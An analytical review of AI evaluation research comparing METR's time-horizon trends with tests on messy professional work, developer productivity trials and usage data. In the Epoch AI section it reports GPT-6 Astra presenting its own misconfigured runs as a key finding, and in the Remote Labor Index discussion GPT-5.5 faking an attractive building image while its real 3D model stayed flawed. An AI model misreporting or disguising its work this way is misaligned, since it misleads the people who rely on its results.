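Kinniment and colleagues were looking for abilities that could speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also studied this kind of acceleration, inside one company. The one-week horizons and 3.6-month doubling time in Kinniment and colleagues' updated chart depend on tasks much longer than those in the earlier suites. METR largely had to estimate how long these tasks would take people.

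Errors in those estimates matter more when the trend covers a short period. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons double about 3.3 times a year. Suppose METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true times and its shorter times are correct. In a one-year trend, one of the 3.3 doublings would then be an error, and the true doubling time would be about five months, still shorter than the seven months in the original paper.

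### Designing an evaluation

METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in the evaluation-design task useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. These accounts are compatible if the bar was a minimum standard below real usefulness and Faisal did not count borderline ratings as clearing it.

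An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model proposes to test research judgement by showing an AI pairs of published papers and asking which paper in each pair has more citations. A program could score the answers, but an AI could do well by recognising famous authors or fashionable topics. No software test would reveal this fault, so a person has to think of it.

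Such faults can take a long time to surface even when experts design the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks behind its published results and changed another 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. Since METR's own designers dropped or corrected 40% of their tasks, it would be useful to know how its staff would rate first drafts by people. Newsroom America reports no such comparison. In the study of code review, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows why one is needed.

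Missing context may also explain part of the result. An evaluation is useful to METR only if it adds to what METR already has. An outsider may not know which ideas the staff have tried and dropped, so a good human specialist with the same instructions might also fail. If METR gave outside specialists those instructions and rated their designs mixed in with the models', the ratings would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

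The press accounts don't give the number of designs, which also matters. If METR's staff rated ten and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% interval). With none useful out of 30, that limit would be just under 10%.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a similar task in September, using *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), a dataset of arguments with human ratings. The November task may be the same one, but Newsroom America doesn't name the dataset.

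LMCA contains 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human reference rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and six narrower qualities. These are centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight (roughly, padding) and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the dataset to test Gemma and Qwen models, describes the procedure. The model reads the position, the critique and a condensed version of the rating guide, reasons step by step, and gives its own seven scores. A formula then measures how far they are from the human's:

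loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the difference between the model's score and the human's, and a lower loss is better. Multiplying centrality by strength gives little credit to a strong objection to a side issue. If the human scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, the formula uses only overall quality and clarity, weighted equally.

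In an invented example, the position is that it is wrong to create a person whose life will be full of suffering. The critique is that nobody can be wronged by being created, because someone who doesn't exist can't be harmed. The reference rater finds this critique clear but weak, while the model rates it highly.

| Quality | Human | Model | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
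| Centrality × strength | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Clarity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Dead weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.30** |

The loss of 0.30 shows that the model disagreed with one person, who may have been wrong. Philosophers argue over whether creating someone can wrong them, and some would side with the model. A loss therefore means little until other qualified people have rated the same critiques. If they typically differ from the reference rater by 0.25, a model that averages 0.20 is doing better than they are, but if they differ by only 0.10, it is doing much worse. Newsroom America reports that the models in November fell short of human performance, but does not give the size of the gap.

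Under this formula, a model could also improve its average by avoiding extreme scores, without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If the human's overall scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rater who gave every critique 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for one who guessed at random.

Judgement is hard to score automatically, so LMCA stores a person's ratings of a set of critiques. A program can then use those ratings to score any number of models on the same critiques. The program cannot score a critique that nobody has rated, or detect when a model's judgement is better than the reference rater's.

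### Open-ended research

METR also gave Mythos 5.1 two research tasks that differ in how easily anyone can check the result. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The other, called Sunlight, tests whether an agent can carry out open-ended research and write a report on it. A clock and an accuracy target settle the first, while someone has to decide whether a report asked the right questions.

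Claude Mythos 5 had already shown this contrast in June. It made poor choices on an open-ended research task, but did so well on hard software tasks that METR couldn't find its upper limit. It solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions on the difficult ones. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Task length alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the model solved many long tasks when a program could check the answer.

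### Training on whatever a program can score

One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. When a program scores the attempts, each additional one takes only computing time. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each attempt, grading a million of them would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

The table compares this cost for different kinds of work.

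| Task | What settles whether the result is good | Human effort to score one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Software tests | None |
| Training a small model quickly | A clock and an accuracy target | None |
| Rating a critique in LMCA | A stored human rating | None, if someone has already rated it |
| Designing an evaluation | A specialist's opinion | The specialist's time |
| Choosing a research direction | How the research turns out | Possibly months of work |

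Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and that AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. To build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate performance on real work at all, a designer would have to make tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments, which Kwa considers hard. Even if no one trained on METR's tasks, practice on thousands of similar ones would raise scores in much the same way.

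Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to a simpler problem: benchmarks that need mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks. This would make time horizons too long even if no model had been trained on similar tasks. But if the choice of tasks were the only cause, the gap between benchmarks and real work could stay constant. Kwa's point gives a reason for it to grow, because companies keep adding training environments for checkable work.

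*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, offers some support for this. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately targeted these fields, that a program can easily check the answers, and that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

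Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets without external tools, although a program scores that code too. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working in this way. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If its explanation is right, companies' choice of what to train on matters most, and automatic scoring only makes the training cheaper. Progress on judgement could then speed up quite suddenly if companies found an affordable way to train it.

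### Skills that carry over, and models as graders

Practice on checkable work may also improve judgement. A programmer who fixes many bugs learns which explanations to try first, and a model might learn in a similar way. Earlier experiments modestly support this. A small model that learned to ask useful questions about databases also asked better questions about software. The share of working code that met quality standards was also higher for the newest models than for the oldest. The rise from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" is also consistent with this, because no simple program could have scored the usefulness of an evaluation during training. But companies can pay specialists to rate a model's work, so some of the gain may come from direct practice.

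Developers can also collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model to predict them, so that a person doesn't have to judge every attempt. They have long used this method to teach chatbots to give helpful answers. Another option is to have a capable model grade another model's work against written guidelines. If the grader is good enough, developers can train judgement nearly as easily as programming.

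A grader's mistakes do the most damage when good work is rare. Suppose a model grader approves 90% of good evaluation designs and 10% of bad ones. If half of the designs are good, 90% of those it approves are good. If only one design in 100 is good, the figure falls to about 8%, and training would mostly reward bad designs. Models would be closer to the second case on evaluation design, since METR's staff found nothing useful in their work there.

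The philosophy task tests the skill that a model grader needs. If models rate arguments less reliably than people do, the models they are used to train will learn some of their errors. Improvement on this task would therefore be a useful early sign that training on judgement was becoming practical.

### OpenAI's uneven results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's report, describes a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running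 a trained model.

The distinction between checkable work and judgement doesn't fully explain these results. Agents did well at watching a training run, which can require judgement about whether an odd pattern matters. They usually failed at the inference code, even though a program can check much of it by comparing its outputs and speed with the old version's. Unfamiliar code and the difficulty of the job may have mattered more there than a lack of clear feedback.

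The horizon on OpenAI's research tasks looks short compared with METR's chart. A success rate of 46% implies a time horizon of about 2.5 hours under METR's formula, with a typical task length of three hours and the slope of 0.86 used earlier. A working week is 16 times as long. But if OpenAI measures task length by the time its own researchers would need, the researchers' familiarity with the work could account for most of the difference. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, so a task that takes an insider 2.5 hours might take an outsider 12 to 45 hours.

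The difference is larger when the required success rate is 80%. Naam calculates that horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores are then 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. He lists the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. Such tasks should be rarer in METR's suite, because METR checks its tasks and corrects or removes faulty ones. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. By METR's formula, this reduces the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds, even though the agent's ability is the same. Recognising and reporting an impossible request is a valuable skill, but a simple success rate doesn't count it as a success.

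OpenAI's September post in the same series announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It may often fail at tasks that long, since METR's formula gives a success rate of about one in eight on a three-day task with the 2.5-hour horizon from the November figures. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

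### Why no trend is available yet

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Newsroom America reports that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Two tasks are too few to represent judgement in general, and both are close to the interests of AI researchers. A model that designs poor evaluations might be good at deciding which of two duplicate billing records to keep, or the reverse.

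METR researchers rated the evaluation designs, which makes sense for a test of whether METR would use them. But the ratings reflect one organisation's preferences, and another group of evaluators might prefer cheaper tests or care about different risks. If the researchers knew that a model had written a design, they may also have judged it more harshly, as many software practitioners say they do with AI-written code.

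The improvement over the past year is evidence that models aren't stuck on such work, but it can't be turned into a doubling time because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no known size. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on METR's checkable tasks would have grown tenfold in the same year, and it is unknown whether the change in ratings was larger or smaller. If METR also rated designs by newcomers and by staff with one or five years' experience, it could express a model's progress as years of human experience.

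Measuring a trend also requires testing several generations of models with graders whose standards stay the same. Researchers who have just seen better designs may raise their expectations, which would hide some of the progress. METR could check for this by mixing old designs with new ones and hiding who or what wrote them. Matt Putz, a co-author of the November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to do another round of reading for each new model, while a program can score the model on checkable tasks within hours of its release.

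## Tests on complete pieces of professional work

METR's evaluation-design task covered one kind of work that its own staff do. Other groups have tested AI on complete jobs from many professions, such as writing a research report, drawing a floor plan or doing a full day of office duties. AI does not score lowest on the messiest of these tests. Much of the difference in scores comes from how strictly the work is graded, how long the tasks are and what specialist skills they need. The Remote Labor Index has the clearest record of change over time, and models have improved on it at least as fast as one would expect from METR's tidy tasks.

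### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do the work of Epoch's employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and started with about as much context as a new employee would have. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

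Epoch AI graded the results against rubrics that list the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

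One task was to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style. The model received many examples but had to work out what they had in common. Fable 5.1 produced a graph with too much information to be easy to read, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious error in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Such a report could meet many items on a rubric, since the experiment ran and the analysis followed from the data, and still mislead anyone who relied on it. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that meeting 65% of the rubric does not mean the models are 65% of the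 way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first.

The standard is also stricter than the one new employees normally face, since they get comments on their first draft and revise it. The models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as in METR's code-review study.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two in its title. None met the employee standard, although those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This result is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because it came about a month after the first test and would have been the same if the average score had risen from 65% to 90%.

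Epoch AI also removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If the task had stayed in and the leaders had scored 100% on it, their average would have been about 68%. The effect is small so far, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average could stay low even as AI takes over more of the work.

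### How much mess the tests keep

OpenAI's GDPval is broader than Epoch AI's test, which covers one small organisation. It includes 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned typical pieces of their work into tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Other experts then compare a model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which (described in *ShellBench*, 2026). At launch, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. But the person who prepares a task has already decided what the job is and which facts are relevant, and models did better when the tasks gave them more context.

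*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In one project, the agent has to turn a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom. The client's wishes are real, but the client has already written them into a brief.

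*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of work. More than 250 experts contributed, mostly by submitting finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. The researchers wanted programs to do the scoring, so they rejected open-ended work. "Design an RPG game with monsters" was unsuitable because nobody could check the result objectively, whereas a program could check a rebuilt version of an existing game by comparing its maps and characters with the original's. The selected tasks still involve professional software and are as long as real projects, but they leave little need for judgement about what to make.

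Each of the 56 tasks in *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) is a nine-hour day in a simulated company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has to work out its duties, change priorities as new events arrive, and get colleagues to do parts of a project that only they can complete. It fails the whole day if it misses one required duty or does anything the rules prohibit.

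| Test | Who wrote the tasks | Context | Who grades | Standard for success | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tasks | Epoch AI, from its own work | A new employee's; the rest must be found | Epoch AI, with rubrics | Every requirement met | 65% of requirements (October 2026); no model met the standard (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Mostly supplied | Experts, without knowing who did the work | As good as a professional's result | Approaching experts (October 2025) |
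| Remote Labor Index | Freelance clients | A client's brief and files | Human graders | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025); 16.1% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts, from finished projects | Supplied | Programs, with AI judges for some visual work | Full marks | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| ORGWorld | Researchers, with expert review | Spread across systems, a handbook and colleagues | Programs | Every duty done, no rule broken | 69.6% (December 2026) |

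The billing department's move to a new database would be a different task in each test. In GDPval, the model would get a request with the old records attached, and experts would compare its converted records with a professional's. Agents' Last Exam would score the converted records against a correct set, so the task's author would first have to decide which old records to move and how to handle duplicates. In ORGWorld, the rule on duplicates could be in the handbook, and only one colleague might know what status code 7 means.

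### Whether messiness explains the low scores

The best agent passed only 24% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, compared with 69.6% of the workdays in ORGWorld, even though the Agents' Last Exam tasks come with full instructions and involve no colleagues or sudden changes of plan. This suggests that messiness isn't the main obstacle, but part of the difference comes from timing, because the ORGWorld leader, Claude Fable 5.2, is newer than any model in the June results for Agents' Last Exam. Of the 18 models that Wong tested on ORGWorld, 13 solved fewer than 20% of the workdays. ORGWorld's colleagues also follow scripts, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test, which makes them more predictable than real colleagues. The comparison therefore can't establish that messy work is easier, but it shows that a low score on a test is poor evidence that its tasks are messy.

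Sun and colleagues report a comparison that holds more things constant. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that agents do by typing commands. It scored 23.3% on the part of Agents' Last Exam that agents can also attempt by command line. Programs check the results of both tests, and neither test depends on colleagues or vague requests. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam differ mainly in being much longer and needing more specialist knowledge. By METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, tasks about 23 times as long would produce the whole drop without any effect from messiness. An increase of that size, from one hour to about three working days, is plausible for projects that took experts days or weeks.

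Judging by the same figures, trouble with graphical software isn't the main cause either. About a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam rely mainly on such software, but Codex did no better on the command-line part than on the test as a whole (23.3% against 24.0%). Visual quality matters more in the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture, 3D design, animation and video. The Decoder reports that a ring Claude Fable 5 designed for one project was clearly better than earlier models' attempts but still looked unprofessional up close. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model remained flawed.

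File problems were common in the early results too. According to a reader's comment under the post by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of failed freelance projects had work below a professional standard, and 35.7% had incomplete or malformed files. A model that can't export a usable 3D file will fail even if the client's brief is clear.

Lack of specialist knowledge is another likely cause. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of using the software a professional would use. The researchers attribute the failures more to missing knowledge of the field than to poor execution. Some could also come from misread instructions, so the categories don't fully separate missing knowledge from ambiguous instructions.

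#### All-or-nothing grading

A test's headline score can depend more on how strictly the test counts success than on anything else. The table compares scores for partial credit and complete success on the same work. It includes *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which gives agents programming assignments in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues. The figures for Agents' Last Exam are for Codex with GPT-5.5.

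| Test | Partial credit | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tasks, October | 65% | None |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest group | 65% | 38% |
| Agents' Last Exam, middle group | 36% | 23% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest group | 11% | 0% |
| SWE-CoWork, two leading models | About 63% | Under 8% |

Epoch AI's tasks and the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam have the same partial score, but the complete success rate is zero on Epoch AI's tasks and 38% on the easiest group. The low average for the hardest group follows almost from its definition, because Sun and colleagues describe it as the tasks on which most agents score 0%.

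A strict standard also magnifies small differences between models, as it did on HiL-Bench. If an ORGWorld workday had ten independent duties, a model that handled each correctly 85% of the time would complete 20% of its days, and one that did so 96.4% of the time would complete about 70%. This may be why Fable 5.2 is so far ahead of most other models. Employers may still be right to use a strict standard, since doing nine duties well doesn't make it acceptable to send customers the wrong bills.

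#### Changing only the mess

*WorkWorlds* (2026) is one of a few studies that measure the effect of messiness more directly. It compared two versions of the same work. Agents met 76.7% of the requirements in an environment that experts had prepared for the task, and 68.0% when they got everything that the employee could see. If this were a success rate on whole tasks, the time horizon would be about 40% shorter under METR's formula. That is less than three months of progress at the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months. The drop is modest, and it includes only the added difficulty of finding the right material, not of deciding what the job should be.

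In Xuan's experiment, agents normally start with a brief handover note and have to collect the requirements from colleagues and records. When the models GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving got all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. Missing information was therefore one of several obstacles, and the others were enough to make the agents fail nearly every assignment.

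Claude Opus 5.5 met some of those obstacles in the same study. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When colleagues put off answering, agents often failed to ask again. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

*CoworkerBench* suggests that agents are particularly weak at organisational work. They passed 92.8% of its technical checks but only 69.7% of its organisational ones, though the organisational checks may simply be harder. The three studies together suggest that messiness lowers partial-credit scores by roughly 9 to 23 points. A drop of that size is large enough to matter to an employer, but too small to explain why the best agents failed three quarters of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and more than four fifths of the freelance projects.

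### Progress compared with tidy benchmarks

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose 13.6 percentage points in nine months, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). In Epoch AI's test of the strategy game Slay the Spire, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months. These two results alone don't establish that progress on real projects is much slower.

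But percentage points are misleading for scores this close to zero, so odds are a better measure. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's formula implies that the odds of success on its tasks should have grown about 4.4-fold in nine months. On the Remote Labor Index they grew 7.5-fold:

(0.161 / 0.839) / (0.025 / 0.975) ≈ 7.5

The launch score is the weakest part of this calculation, since 2.5% of 240 projects is only six successes. With so few, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and at 5% the odds would have grown less than fourfold. The July score has a smaller problem, which is that Fable 5 did not finish every project. According to The Decoder, its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed all the missing ones. The data are therefore consistent with progress at METR's pace or faster, and they do not support the idea that AI is improving much more slowly at freelance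 work.

Most of the gain came from one model, so the trend could look quite different after the next update. In the same update, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's score or less. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, behind much older systems. The gains may also have come from better visual and 3D work. If so, they would show rapid progress on real projects, but not that models had become better at handling vague requests or difficult colleagues.

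GDPval gives a second, weaker comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' results improved roughly linearly over time, which is compatible with the exponential growth on METR's chart. When a model succeeds about half the time, each doubling of its horizon adds about 15 percentage points to its success rate under METR's formula. So if horizons double at regular intervals, success on a fixed set of tasks rises almost linearly until it gets close to 100%. GDPval may overstate progress on similar work outside the benchmark, because OpenAI published 220 of its tasks and an automatic grading service, which other developers could use to improve their models' scores.

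Scores on long computer workflows have also risen quickly. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.8 had earlier completed 20.6% of the workflows and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The gain is 52 percentage points if OpenAI's figure measures completed workflows, and about 18 if it measures partial credit.

The evidence for a slower trend comes mainly from Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its Slay the Spire games at the basic difficulty but met only 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's tasks. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), eight points more than Fable 5.1, but it still didn't meet the employee standard. These results show that the same models do much better on benchmarks than on professional work, but they can't show whether the two are improving at different rates.

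ORGWorld could soon provide a better test because it has more of the mess that comes from working with other people. If the odds of success on its workdays grow at METR's pace, the best score should rise from 69.6% to about 88% in a little over seven months. If the best score is still near 70% then, that would suggest that AI is improving more slowly at organisational work. However, with only 56 workdays, chance could move any single score by about 10 points.

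## Evidence from AI in use at work

In ORGWorld and the Remote Labor Index, an agent has to finish a job alone. Most people who use AI at work instead choose which jobs to hand over, supply facts the AI lacks and correct it when it goes wrong. Evidence from ordinary use covers messier work than most benchmarks, but it measures what people and AI achieve together. By late 2026, AI was saving people time on many tasks and probably speeding up research at Anthropic. These gains don't show how long a messy task AI could finish without help.

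### A slowdown in early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 jobs from their normal work on large, mature open-source projects, leaving out the very longest ones, according to AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by METR's Joel Becker. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each job, and banned chatbots, coding agents and AI autocompletion on the jobs where they couldn't. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but jobs took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

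Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes for a job without AI. With AI, the developer spends 15 minutes explaining the job, waiting and checking the result, and starts from scratch if the result is unusable. If the AI's work is usable with probability p, the expected time in minutes is

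15 + (1 − p) × 60

Suppose a developer who could do a job in an hour first spends 15 minutes trying it with AI, and does it by hand if the AI fails. Trying AI saves time on average only if its chance of success, p, is above 25%. A one-hour horizon seems to imply p = 50%, which would cut the expected time to 45 minutes. But the horizon is measured in newcomers' time, and newcomers took at least 5.5 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. For a job that takes a newcomer 5.5 hours, METR's formula with a slope of 0.86 gives p ≈ 19%, so the job takes the developer about 64 minutes with AI, or 6% longer than without it. If newcomers need 18 times as long, p falls to 8% and the job takes 17% longer. The 15 minutes are invented, so the closeness to the 19% slowdown METR measured means little, but the example shows that a model with a one-hour horizon can still slow down someone who knows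 the project well.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because AI time horizons have since grown from about an hour to about a week, and developers have switched to agents that work on their own for much longer.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

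Its main reason is that more developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put others off too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

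A few missing jobs like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine four-hour jobs that AI shortens by 5% and one 20-hour job that it cuts to two hours. Across all ten jobs, AI saves 35% of the total time. If the developer submits only the nine small ones, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

The tasks that developers did submit had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either job took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, finds speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Its combined estimate of 20% rests on assumptions chosen to favour a high speed-up, so it indicates how much selection might matter and isn't a best guess.

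METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, giving every participant the same tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

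### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

Researchers who study records of AI use don't have to persuade people to work without it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR compared these estimates with the time staff spent, which it measured by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

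By this measure, the staff completed these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity. In a check of 34 cases, GPT-5's time estimates were usually longer than people's own. The staff's own estimates of their speed-up were also all lower than the calculated ones.

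Even an accurate figure would apply only to the tasks that people did with AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. The day contains 20 hours' worth of work, an overall speed-up of 2.5, if the researcher needed all the extra code. If the researcher needed only as much code as four hours at normal speed would produce, the same day's work takes five hours instead of eight, and the speed-up is 1.6.

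People often use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. METR examined eight code changes and found that staff would not have made about half of them without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more extreme case from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic counts the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save four years of an engineer's time. Epoch AI similarly says that the engineers on OpenAI's Codex project would have built less, or built it differently, without AI.

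### Success and task length in real conversations

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude succeeded on tasks of different lengths in November 2025. Claude judged success from the transcripts and estimated how long each task would take a person. When businesses' software sent the requests, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, success fell more slowly with task length, and the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same period, was about two hours.

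Neither figure means that AI copes better with real work than with METR's tasks, because success declines so gently with task length that a small error in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the shorter and longer business tasks averaged half an hour and six hours, the implied slope is about 0.24, compared with 0.86 for METR's tasks. At that slope, if Claude overestimated success by only five percentage points, the horizon would come out about twice as long as it should.

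Users also choose which tasks to give AI. Suppose half of a company's three-hour jobs suit AI. It succeeds on 80% of those and 20% of the rest, so its success rate over all the jobs is 50%. If employees hand over 90% of the suitable jobs and 10% of the others, the records will show a success rate of 74%. In the billing department, an employee might ask Claude to write the conversion program but decide personally which duplicate customers to merge. The conversation would look like a success on a billing job, although Claude never attempted the messiest part.

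Conversation also helps because people can split up a long job and check each part. If each of eight independent steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of completing them all is 17%, as calculated earlier. If a user spots every failure and asks for one more attempt, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the overall chance rises to 72%. Businesses' software sends a single request without this back-and-forth, which may explain why its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer.

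This selection also makes usage records poor evidence of a trend. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not have a higher success rate, because users may give it harder versions of similar tasks.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows how much people still contribute. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Novices had success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. In sessions that ran into trouble, the figure was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

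The study compares sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, so easier tasks don't fully explain the difference. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and a user may look more knowledgeable just because the session went well. Even so, the results suggest that an AI's apparent success on messy work comes partly from the user's context and judgement.

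### Open-ended work inside Anthropic

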